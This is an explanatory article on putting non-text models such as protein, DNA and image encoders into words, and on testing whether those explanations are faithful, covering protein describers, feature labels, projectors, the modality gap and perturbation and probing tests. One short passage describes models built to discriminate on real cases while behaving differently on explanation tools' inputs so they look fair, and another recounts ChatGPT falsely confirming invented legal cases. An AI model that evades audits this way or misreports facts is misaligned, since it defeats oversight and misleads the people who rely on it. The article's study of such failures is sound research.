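# Explaining non-text models in words, and whether the explanations can be trusted

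## What does it mean to explain a non-text model in words?

Neural networks now work on many kinds of data besides text, such as photographs, protein sequences, genomes, gene activity in single cells and electrical recordings from the brain. Each kind is called a *modality*. A network trained on one of these modalities usually outputs numbers or labels that mean little to most readers. Researchers therefore increasingly connect it to a language model, a network trained to produce text, and have the language model describe in ordinary sentences what the data contain or what the other network has learned from them. These sentences tend to read well whether or not they are true, and it is often unclear exactly what they describe.

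### A paragraph about a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one per amino acid. *Prot2Text-V2* (Fei, Chatziannastasis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes such a string and writes a short account of what the protein does. The string first goes through ESM-2, a network trained on millions of protein sequences. ESM-2 is the *encoder*, the part that turns the input into numbers other networks can use. It produces one long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each amino acid. A small network called the projector converts the embeddings into the form in which a language model takes in words, and the language model (LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct) then writes the description. Fei and colleagues trained the model on 248,312 proteins from Swiss-Prot, the hand-curated part of the UniProt database, so it learned to write descriptions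 like a curator's.

Some of the model's descriptions are close to the curators' text, but others contain errors that the wording gives a casual reader no reason to suspect. For example, one protein protects a bacterium against a toxin that the UniProt entry names as BC_0920. The model also described a protein that confers immunity, but it named the toxin BC_0922 and added remarks about competition within biofilms that are not in the entry. Fei and colleagues did not test the descriptions in the laboratory, which they list as a limitation.

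Copying a similar protein's description can score about as well as generating a new one. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), which introduces a competing model, compared Prot2Text-V2 with a procedure that finds the training protein with the nearest embedding and copies its description. On BLEU-4, which measures how many phrases of one to four words a text shares with the reference, copying scored 42.9 and Prot2Text-V2 scored 39.0. Fei and colleagues report 43.3 for Prot2Text-V2 in their own set-up, which would put the two about level. Copying does well partly because curators reuse their wording. Of the 4,203 test proteins, 2,140 have a description that also occurs in the training set. On the remaining 2,063, Prot2Text-V2's score fell to 15.9.

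The model still uses the sequence. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) combined the sequence of one protein with the name of another, and the description followed the sequence in 97.0% of cases. Such a description is therefore decent evidence that the sequence resembles those of proteins with a known function. It is much weaker evidence for a protein unlike anything in Swiss-Prot, and it doesn't show how the network arrived at its wording.

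### The protein, the network and the answer

The sentence "This protein is an enzyme" describes a protein, so a biologist can check it in the lab without examining the model.

Other sentences are about the network's internal activity. The smallest thing one can measure there is a *unit*, a single artificial neuron, which gives one number in response to an input. Units turn out to be poor subjects for sentences, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call this superposition: the network packs more concepts into its activity than it has units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, write the idea as

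x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x is the network's activity at one amino acid, b is a constant, and each d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary. Each f(x) measures how strongly its direction is present. Training pushes most of these numbers to zero, so a handful of dictionary entries must account for each input. Each dictionary entry is called a *feature*. Simon and Zou applied the method to a small version of ESM-2 with 320 units per layer, using a dictionary of 10,420 entries. In any one layer, up to 2,548 features clearly matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, compared with at most 46 units.

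The label "this feature responds to zinc-binding sites" is true if the feature is active at those sites and inactive elsewhere. If the feature is also active at a similar site that binds no zinc, the network has misjudged that protein, but the label may still be a fair summary of what the network represents. Language models now write such labels in bulk. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet forty proteins per feature, chosen to span different levels of the feature's activity, and asked for a description. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features of a newer protein model.

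A label can also fit only part of the time. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and its developers had linked one of its features to prophages, which are viral sequences inserted in bacterial genomes. The benchmark study *LAMBDA* found that the feature was cleanly active within prophage regions in some genomes, but had a noisy baseline or scattered activity unrelated to prophages in others.

Other sentences explain why the model gave a particular output, such as "it called this protein an enzyme because of these three amino acids". They need more evidence than a label does, because a network can represent something that doesn't affect any of its answers. Fang and colleagues found two biological models whose answers followed the accompanying text even though the protein or DNA embeddings contained information that predicted the answer.

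To support a claim about why a model gave an answer, researchers have to change the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. Lu and colleagues tested RumiFold this way by replacing the amino acids that carry out an enzyme's chemistry, and their immediate neighbours, with a bland substitute. The model had called 1,448 enzymes catalytic, and it stopped doing so for 32% of them, compared with 3% when the replacements were made elsewhere. This supports the explanation "because of the active site", but the active site is at best part of the reason for the model's answer. In a further experiment on 369 enzymes, erasing the annotated active-site positions from the model's internal record changed the answer much less than erasing the positions to which the model gave most attention.

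### Plausible, faithful and correct

The usual terms for judging explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. For texts about units and features, "faithful" can also cover an accurate statement of what the network represents. Non-text models need a third term, because their inputs come from objects with their own properties. A description is *correct* if it is true of the object, whatever the model did. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on vision-language models, warns against confusing correctness with faithfulness, since a sound argument for the right answer need not be the one the model's output was based on.

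*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives a medical example that helps distinguish the three. A diagnostic model receives a chest X-ray and a clinical note and returns "pneumonia", but a clinician sees no sign of pneumonia in the X-ray. The model's output depended on the phrase "common cold" in the note, and not on the image. Standard explanation tools, run on each input separately, still produce a heat map over the lungs and highlight words in the note, as if the model had used both.

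The heat map's explanation in words would be something like "haziness in the lungs indicates pneumonia". This is plausible, but it is false about both the patient and the model. The explanation "the output depended on the phrase 'common cold'" is faithful, but it doesn't describe anything in the lungs, and no clinician would accept it as grounds for the diagnosis.

A sentence can also be correct without being believable or based on the model's input. Lu and colleagues recount that the enzymatic function of the human protein TMEM68 was unknown until 2023, when experiments showed that it makes triacylglycerol, a fat. Suppose that some years earlier, a model had written that TMEM68 makes triacylglycerol after someone mistakenly gave it another protein's sequence. The sentence would have been correct, but a careful curator would have had little reason to believe it, and the model would not have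 derived it from the input.

The mixed cases are probably more dangerous in practice. If the patient in Agarwal's example really has hazy lungs, the sentence about haziness is true and convinces the clinician, even though the model ignored the X-ray. The fault shows only when a later patient's note is misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who receives a forecast of reoffending with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will act on it.

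Jacovi and Goldberg's account applies to the protein paragraph because Prot2Text-V2 learned from curators' prose. Training a text generator on explanations that people wrote rewards resemblance to those explanations. They observe that plausibility then dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Comparing Prot2Text-V2's output with UniProt is a reasonable test of correctness, but not of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing faithfulness against human-provided answers, because one should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also rule out human ratings of the explanation, because anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

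Even a measured benefit to users is little evidence that an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the tool because the highlights look sensible only when the model is right, but the highlights would be false as an account of what influenced the model's output.

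What does count as a test is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing methods lean on three assumptions, none of them secure:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- Similar decisions on similar inputs have similar reasons, so their explanations should also be similar.
- Parts of the input contribute independently of one another, so erasing the parts that an explanation ranks highest should change the output.

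The first of these fits badly here if the agreement covers only a finite set of test cases. For example, a pneumonia model that uses the X-ray and one that uses the note can agree on nearly every patient in a test set. The last is doubtful wherever a model combines two inputs, since the weight of a shadow on the X-ray may depend on what the note contains. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are far better at refuting faithfulness than at establishing it, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a counter-example will exist somewhere. They therefore want faithfulness judged by degree, for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than as a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, in which different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

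### Language as a bridge, and an objection

In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) are optimistic about explaining models in natural language. Older explanation tools were limited to formats such as heat maps or rankings of inputs. An explanation in words can describe a complex pattern at whatever level of detail the reader needs, cite evidence, and discuss what would have happened if the input had been different. The reader can also ask follow-up questions, and Singh and colleagues cite interviews in which physicians and policymakers strongly preferred explanations in the form of a dialogue. They also argue that language can help people understand kinds of data that are hard to interpret unaided, such as DNA, chemical compounds and images.

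Singh and colleagues give the extension to non-text models only a few sentences in a paper mostly about text and tables. They present it first as an opportunity and later as one of the ways language models could help people discover new knowledge from data. As examples of connecting language to other modalities, they cite three earlier systems: Galactica, a language model for science; a model that links molecular structures with text; and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. These systems show that such connections are possible, but not that explanations produced through them are accurate.

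The case is stronger than those citations alone, because nobody has to take the sentence on trust. Singh and colleagues define interpretation as extracting knowledge about "relationships either contained in data or learned by the model", which covers the protein as well as the network. A sentence about either can be treated as a hypothesis and tested, by checking whether a description of a component predicts how that component behaves, or whether a stated pattern lets a language model predict the data. A checkable guess about a stretch of DNA is useful to a geneticist even if its source is unreliable.

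Singh and colleagues put hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanation, first among the challenges. The freedom of natural language makes it easy for an explanation to depart from the evidence, whether in the input or in what the model learned during training. They cite work in which language models gave explanations that seemed right but were inconsistent with the same models' answers to related questions.

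In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the problem with a language model's explanations of its own output is more fundamental than how often they are wrong. When a user asks a model to explain an output, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the output, by predicting one word after another to suit the request. This procedure does not consult any record of the training data, parameters or internal activity that led to the output, so, Sarkar argues, the explanation cannot reflect that information. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, or even improve it, but the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer.

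Sarkar reserves the term "mechanismal explanations" for accounts derived from the model's actual workings, such as methods that score how much each part of the input contributed. He calls texts like E "exoplanations", because they are outside the process they appear to describe. His example of the harm they can do is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented cases. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the answer that they were. He thinks such texts can still be useful. Someone who has asked for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and rarely how the language model came to write it. Arguments for and against an output can help a user judge it, provided nobody presents them as an account of how the model produced it.

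The two positions are largely compatible. The explanations Singh and colleagues describe are mainly claims about data, which an experiment can check, while Sarkar objects to claims about a model's reasons. His objection mostly doesn't apply to the feature labels in InterPLM, because Claude wrote them from measurements of another network's activity, not its own. It applies fully when a user asks a protein model why it called something an enzyme and trusts the reply as a report of the model's actual reasons.

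Even there, the argument shows only that E is not a report. E could still happen to be accurate. Sarkar mentions one study in which language models' own accounts of which inputs mattered performed about as well as LIME, a standard scoring method. His premise about access also depends on the design of the system. In RumiFold, the pass that writes the answer draws directly on internal states that the model computed, at every layer, while predicting the protein's shape. That pass therefore has access to information about the earlier computation, but only experiments can show how much of it the sentences convey.

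## How does a non-text signal reach a language model?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called a word embedding, and computes everything else from those lists. The table has no entry for a photograph or a voltage recording. Researchers can write the signal out as text, have another model describe it, compare it with sentences in a shared numerical space, or convert it into numbers that stand in for word embeddings.

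Any of these routes can lose information without any visible sign in the output, because the language model can always fall back on its *language prior*, which is what it would say based only on the question and its training.

### Writing the signal out as text

A protein sequence is already a string of letters, so the user can paste all of it into the prompt. However, the tokenizer splits the string into arbitrary fragments that mean little to a model trained mostly on prose, and the prompt does not include the protein's three-dimensional shape.

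*Prot2Chat* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared pasting protein sequences in as text with using a protein encoder. On BLEU-2, which counts matching words and two-word phrases, the language model LLaMA3 scored 4.84 without special training, 6.42 after training on sequences pasted as text, and 33.25 with the encoder's embeddings. The text baseline looks weak, though, since the general chatbot Kimi scored 12.05 after seeing only a few example answers. On a second set of protein questions, the encoder-based system scored 2.11 without further training, below plain LLaMA3's 2.41. Much of the 33.25 may therefore come from learning how the first dataset phrases its answers.

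Measurements are harder to write out than letters. Ten seconds of brain activity from 20 electrodes, sampled 250 times a second, comes to 50,000 numbers. Users have to round them or drop some to fit the prompt, which can remove brief events. The tokenizer may also split a number such as 1048.3 into several pieces, so two nearly equal readings can reach the model as quite different tokens. If the question mentions suspected epilepsy, the model can describe the spikes expected in such a recording without finding any in the numbers.

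Researchers often represent a single cell as a list of gene names. They count the RNA molecules from each gene in the cell and list the genes from most to least active. Cell2Sentence, a 2024 system by Levine and colleagues, uses this format. *AI Mindmeld* (Golkar, Kovalic and Ho, 2026) lists it among the systems that write biological objects as strings and train the language model on them.

Suppose one cell has 90 molecules from the gene ACTB, 40 from CD3D and 12 from IL7R, while another has 90, 13 and 12. Ranked by count, both cells become "ACTB CD3D IL7R", and the threefold difference in CD3D is lost. If researchers keep only the top of the list, weakly active genes are lost too. In return, the format lets the language model use what it learned in training. Biology papers often mention CD3D together with T cells, so a model can identify a T cell from the gene's name alone. It can then add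 claims that are usually true of T cells, whether or not the list supports them.

### Having another model caption it

A captioning model can describe an image in words, and the language model then works from the description alone. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used captions to let a language model compare images that excite or suppress neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro write several sentences about each image, with enough visual detail for someone to rebuild the picture from the text. To check the captions, they gave them to an image generator. The rebuilt pictures resembled their originals much more than they resembled random images. The main object, its pose and its colours were preserved to varying degrees, while fine details varied.

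Captions can leave out details that the final question depends on, because the captioner usually writes before anyone has asked it. If the caption omits the number of windows in a house, the language model cannot count them, but it can still guess a likely number. The captioner also has a language prior, so it may mention a chimney that isn't there because houses usually have one, and the language model cannot tell from the caption that this is an error.

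Golkar and colleagues object more broadly to passing scientific data through words. Someone has to decide which properties of a protein to calculate and write down, and the language model cannot request a missing property if nothing indicates that it would be relevant.

### Placing signal and text in one space

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length. During training it receives a batch of images with their captions. It scales every embedding to length 1 and compares each image with every caption in the batch by taking the dot product, which is high when two embeddings point in similar directions. For image i with embedding vᵢ and captions with embeddings tⱼ, the contrastive loss is

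loss = −log [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ]

The numerator is the term for the correct caption, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss penalises wrong captions that closely match the image. CLIP averages this loss with the same calculation from each caption to all the images. The method also applies to data other than pictures. *ProtChatGPT* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of this form to match a protein's sequence with its three-dimensional structure, and other systems match proteins with sentences.

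Suppose a batch has two captions, τ is 0.1, and an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other. The correct caption's share is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)), or about 0.88, which gives a loss of about 0.13. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 give the same loss. Training therefore pushes an image to be more similar to its own caption than to other captions, but doesn't directly require that similarity to be high.

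In practice it often isn't close. Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it as the length of the difference between the two averages:

gap = ‖ mean(v) − mean(t) ‖

Sharma and Saxena (2026) found in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* that a single direction accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding in CLIP and its relative SigLIP. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews explanations for this separation, called the modality gap. One is that each encoder's embeddings form a narrow cone before training starts, and contrastive training fails to bring the cones together. When researchers manually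 shifted the image and text embeddings towards each other, the contrastive loss rose.

Such a gap doesn't necessarily make the space less useful. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but performance on image classification without task-specific training did not follow the same pattern. Sharma and Saxena found that removing the gap direction can help when a search covers both images and texts, because that direction sorts candidates by type, but removing it can hurt other tasks. The gap does make raw similarity scores hard to interpret, since 0.3 may be an excellent match between an image and a sentence. It also causes problems for a text generator trained only on text embeddings, because image embeddings come from a region absent from its training data.

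A shared space can rank sentences that a person or a language model supplies, but it doesn't write them itself. One sentence will rank first even if none is true, and the language prior affects the result through the choice of candidates. The encoders may also discard information that captions rarely mention, since the training loss barely penalizes them for it. A faint mark on a scan may never affect the ranking if reports in the training data don't describe such marks.

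### Feeding embeddings in place of words

Most current systems that write free text about images or proteins insert the signal among the word embeddings. In ProtChatGPT, for example, an encoder first produces 768 numbers for each amino acid. Because a protein can have hundreds of amino acids, the system uses 32 trainable vectors to compress this output into 32 embeddings, each a weighted mixture of information from the whole chain. A projector then converts these embeddings to the length of the language model's word embeddings, and the system places them in front of the user's question. The language model processes them like any other tokens.

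The simplest projector is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition:

p = We + b

Here e is the encoder's embedding, p is the embedding that the language model receives, and training sets the numbers in W and b. Wang and colleagues' Prot2Chat uses this form but replaces b with a code for each amino acid's position in the chain.

For a small example, let e = (2, 1, 1), let the rows of W be (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and let b = (0.5, 0). Then

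p₁ = 1×2 + 0×1 + 2×1 + 0.5 = 4.5

p₂ = 0×2 + 1×1 − 1×1 + 0 = 0

If the word "enzyme" has the embedding (4, 0.5) and "membrane" has (−1, 3), the protein's vector p = (4.5, 0) is close to "enzyme". A different protein with e = (0, 2, 2) also gives p = (4.5, 0), so the language model cannot distinguish the two, and anything it writes about their differences must come from something other than p.

Any linear map from three numbers to two gives some different inputs the same output. Real projectors often output more numbers than they receive, so they need not merge any inputs, but earlier steps can. The encoder may never have represented the property in question, and compressing a long protein chain into a few embeddings can obscure a change to one amino acid.

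During training, the system adjusts W and b to make a reference text more likely, such as a curator's description of the protein. This does little to preserve details that don't help predict the reference text. For an unfamiliar protein, the language model can still imitate its training texts by writing what such descriptions usually contain. Many systems also train the language model itself, which can help a great deal. Without that step, Prot2Chat's score fell from 33.25 to 12.87. *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* (2025) warns that such training is expensive and can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

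### Why such a simple map can work

Surprisingly, a single matrix can translate between two networks that were trained separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear projection connected a vision model to a language model well enough for captioning and answering questions about images. LLaVA, a vision-language model, made this connection with a two-layer network. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. An image and its caption record the same event, so good models of images and good models of text should come to represent events similarly.

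They support this with an argument about an idealised world, where a contrastive learner ends up with embeddings f that satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a|b) / P(a) ] + c

P(a|b) is the probability of observing a near b, P(a) is its overall probability, and c is a constant. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one sentence, both modalities have the same probabilities, so both learners arrive at the same similarities. But real captions leave things out, and some sentences have no matching image. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech." When they shortened detailed captions, the agreement between language and vision models fell, as expected from this argument.

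Huh and colleagues' main measurement used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted the overlap. More capable language models had more overlap with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

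Part of the earlier evidence for convergence turned out to be an artefact of model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that longer embeddings raise many similarity scores even for unrelated data. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, which can raise the best score by chance. Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level by shuffling which captions went with which images and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layers.

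Across 204 pairings of vision and language models, this correction removed most of the trend in global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of the data. For one common global measure, the correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, so Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence is local.

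Even the agreement on neighbours may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that it collapses on larger datasets unless the number of neighbours counted grows in proportion. In a set of a thousand pictures, a parrot's nearest neighbour may be another bird, but in a set of a million the models would have to agree on a particular parrot in a particular pose. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced agreement at that level of detail.

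Other researchers dispute that the shared structure is only local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the global measures Gröger and colleagues used depend on distances, while the local measure depends only on which items are related. For a fairer comparison, they joined all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links the two models shared. This global measure also rose with capability after the correction. Agreement weakened at both scales once they required the distances to match. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern between language models, with strong global and weaker local alignment. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes some of the confusion to studies using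 measures of different strength, with different sample sizes, layers and corrections.

All these accounts probably have similar practical consequences for a projector. If two networks already group things alike, a simple map can bring a signal into roughly the right region of the language model's space. Finer distinctions have to come from paired training examples, and the language model may blur them where such examples are scarce. Some evidence suggests that the shared structure extends beyond images. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that their embeddings were significantly aligned and became more so as the models improved.

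### Embeddings that the model takes for names

The *AI Mindmeld* experiments show what a language model does with inserted embeddings it was not trained to receive. Golkar and colleagues connected three protein models and three small-molecule models to three language models: the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and the much larger Kimi K2.6. They trained only the connectors between the models.

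Each connector standardises the embedding and applies an affine map, δ = Wz + b, where z is the standardised embedding. It then mixes δ into the language model's internal state h at one placeholder token, in six different layers:

u = (1 − α) h/‖h‖ + α δ/‖δ‖, and the new state is ‖h‖ u/‖u‖

The connector learns a weight α for each layer. This weight sets how far the state turns towards the protein's direction, and the state's length stays the same. Modifying the state at six layers worked better than supplying six embedded tokens at the input, which is the arrangement most similar to an ordinary projector.

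With Kimi K2.6, the protein connectors scored a mean AUROC of 0.92–0.93 on familiar types of yes/no question about new proteins. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. The labels come from database annotations, and a "no" often means only that the database has no such entry. Results on new types of question varied more. The molecule connectors scored 0.89–0.93 on whether a compound was heavier than 329 daltons, but near chance (0.45–0.57) on whether it was a metabolite.

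Golkar and colleagues tested whether language models could use a protein model's embeddings to tell which of two mutations was harmful. A larger protein model improved results with all three language models, but a larger language model did not consistently help, so it did not make up for information missing from the embedding.

When the language models reasoned in writing before answering, they regularly treated the embedding as a name that the user had typed. One repeated the prompt as if it contained the name "Parvalbumin beta", a muscle protein. Another wrote that the user was asking whether "Biotin-16-XX" came from an animal. Golkar and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the models had not been trained on such inputs. The connectors probably contributed too, because Golkar and colleagues had fitted them before the main training to reproduce the language model's internal state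 at the protein's name.

To test whether the embedding works only as a name, they had each language model guess the name and then gave it that guess in place of the embedding. All three models performed worse, but some of the guesses were presumably wrong, so a correct name might have been enough. They therefore compared proteins that have the same name in the database. The embeddings still helped all three models predict which of these proteins belonged to a given lineage and which were longer than 320 amino acids, and the shared name can't distinguish between them.

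Reasoning before answering lowered the mean AUROC on protein questions in all three language models. The test capped reasoning at 200 tokens and included cases that reached the cap, so it doesn't measure how well the models would have done if allowed to finish. But when Kimi K2.6 received the protein's true name as text, reasoning raised its score by 0.03. Golkar and colleagues suggest that the model may settle on a familiar name and then reason mainly from what it knows about that name, leaving the rest of the embedding unused. If so, the written reasoning would be a poor guide to the model's answers without reasoning, which drew on information that no name contains.

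## How can one test whether an explanation follows the signal?

Researchers test whether a description depends on the signal by changing the signal or the network's internal activity and recording what happens to the output. If the explanation is a label for a unit in the network, they can also check whether the label predicts when that unit responds.

### Changing the input

A *perturbation test* changes one input, keeps the others fixed and compares the outputs. The experimenter can delete the input, scramble it (for instance by shuffling a protein's amino acids) or replace it with the same kind of input from another case. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned the last option into a number. For a modality M,

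score(M) = [ accuracy with all inputs − accuracy with M from a random other case ] / Z

Gat and colleagues recommend calculating the score with two versions of the scaling factor Z. To compare tasks, they set Z to 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. To compare models on the same task, they set Z to the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the most common answer is right half the time, the score is 0.40 with the first Z and 0.25 with the second.

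Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the DNA given to one disease model, its accuracy remained 0.847, but 7% of its answers changed. Changed answers are therefore worth counting alongside any drop in accuracy.

If an explanation cites particular parts of the input, the experimenter can change just those parts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two standard measures. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

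comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the cited parts)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(only the cited parts)

If an explanation is good, the model's confidence drops when the cited parts are removed (high comprehensiveness) and stays up when only those parts are kept (a low sufficiency value).

All these results depend on what replaces the missing data. A shuffled protein resembles nothing in the training set, so a network's response to it can be arbitrary. Hase and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to rate the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the network's response to it depends largely on the network's random starting weights and on settings its designers chose. The measured importance of every word therefore depends on those weights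 and settings too.

Earlier critics had argued that one cannot tell whether performance drops because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a given trained model, replacing the parts clearly caused the drop. They object instead that people read the result as evidence of what the model learned from data, which it may not be. They propose also training the model on inputs with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six text datasets. This doesn't help someone who has to judge a finished model, since retraining produces a different one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another partial remedy, which is to draw replacements that fit the rest of the input. For a protein, these might be amino acids found at the same position in its relatives.

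Developers can also exploit the unrealistic inputs that an explanation tool generates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes models that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave differently on these inputs, so the tool makes them look fair.

Deletion tests can also miss an input the model uses if another input carries the same information. Suppose a protein's sequence and its database annotation both indicate an enzyme, and the model answers "enzyme" if either one does. Deleting just one leaves the answer unchanged, so each appears irrelevant, although the model has no other source for its answer. *SHAPE* (2022) shows that the perceptual score depends partly on how strongly the modalities are correlated in the dataset, not only on the model. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deleting both inputs together, or by testing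 each input on cases where the other does not determine the answer.

Changing an input may have little effect for at least three reasons, according to Fang and colleagues: another input may support the same answer, the changed input may contain little useful information, or the model may make little use of the information it contains. They call an input "underutilized" only if a simple baseline can predict the answer from it and changing it still barely affects the model's performance. Where possible, they also control for the information in the other inputs.

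An *evidence conflict* tests the model without scrambled data. The experimenter combines the sequence of protein A with the annotations of protein B, choosing the pair so that the two inputs support different answers, and counts how often the output matches A, B or neither. Each input is natural, but the model has probably never seen such a mismatch. The test also shows only which input the model follows when the two disagree. A model that always follows the annotations in a conflict may still use the sequence when the annotations are vague. Following the annotations may even be sensible if they are usually more reliable.

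### Encoded information and used information

To find out what an embedding contains, researchers train a *linear probe*. They leave the network unchanged and fit a simple classifier to its embeddings of cases with known answers. For a yes/no question, the probe calculates w·e + b from the embedding e and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. High accuracy on new cases means a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers can recover the answer. Low accuracy doesn't prove the information is missing, since a more complex classifier might find it. Fang and colleagues fitted probes before and after the projector, which shows whether the information survives that step.

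A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and training the probe on those labels too. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 0.90 on word classes and 0.85 on random labels has a selectivity of only 0.05, so its 0.90 is weak evidence about the embedding. This random-label control can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one type of probe scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that embeddings contain nothing that helps with random labels.

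Even a sound probe shows only that the network *encodes* the information. Whether the network *uses* it is a separate question, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied by erasing information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed the direction that the probe relied on. For a direction w of length 1, this means replacing the internal state h with

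h′ = h − (w·h)w

They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer, and then used BERT to predict words from what remained.

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property in BERT and how much erasing that property harmed BERT's word prediction. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Broad word classes, such as noun and verb, were about as easy to probe (92%), but erasing them cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the word classes.

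The random control matters because removing many directions can lower accuracy whatever those directions encode. Erasing grammatical relations between words took 738 directions and left accuracy at 7%, but erasing 738 random directions left it at 12%. The result for phrase beginnings also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for random directions.

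*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes can recover a property with high accuracy even when the network's task doesn't require it. The paper also points out that if erasing a property doesn't lower a model's performance, the model didn't need it, but a drop in performance doesn't prove that the property mattered, since erasure may have removed something correlated with it.

### A worked example

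The numbers in this example are invented. A protein describer receives a protein's sequence as embeddings and its database annotations as text. It names the right function for 80% of the test proteins. It scores 79% when the sequence is shuffled and 45% when the annotations are removed. A linear probe on the sequence embedding scores 74%. When the sequence and annotations come from different proteins, the description matches the annotations in 95% of cases.

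Shuffling the sequence lowers the model's accuracy by about 1%, while removing the annotations lowers it by 44%. The probe's score of 0.74 makes it unlikely that the sequence embedding is uninformative, provided that score is well above both guessing and a control task. The model also follows the annotations when they conflict with a real sequence, so the small effect of shuffling isn't just an artifact of scrambled input.

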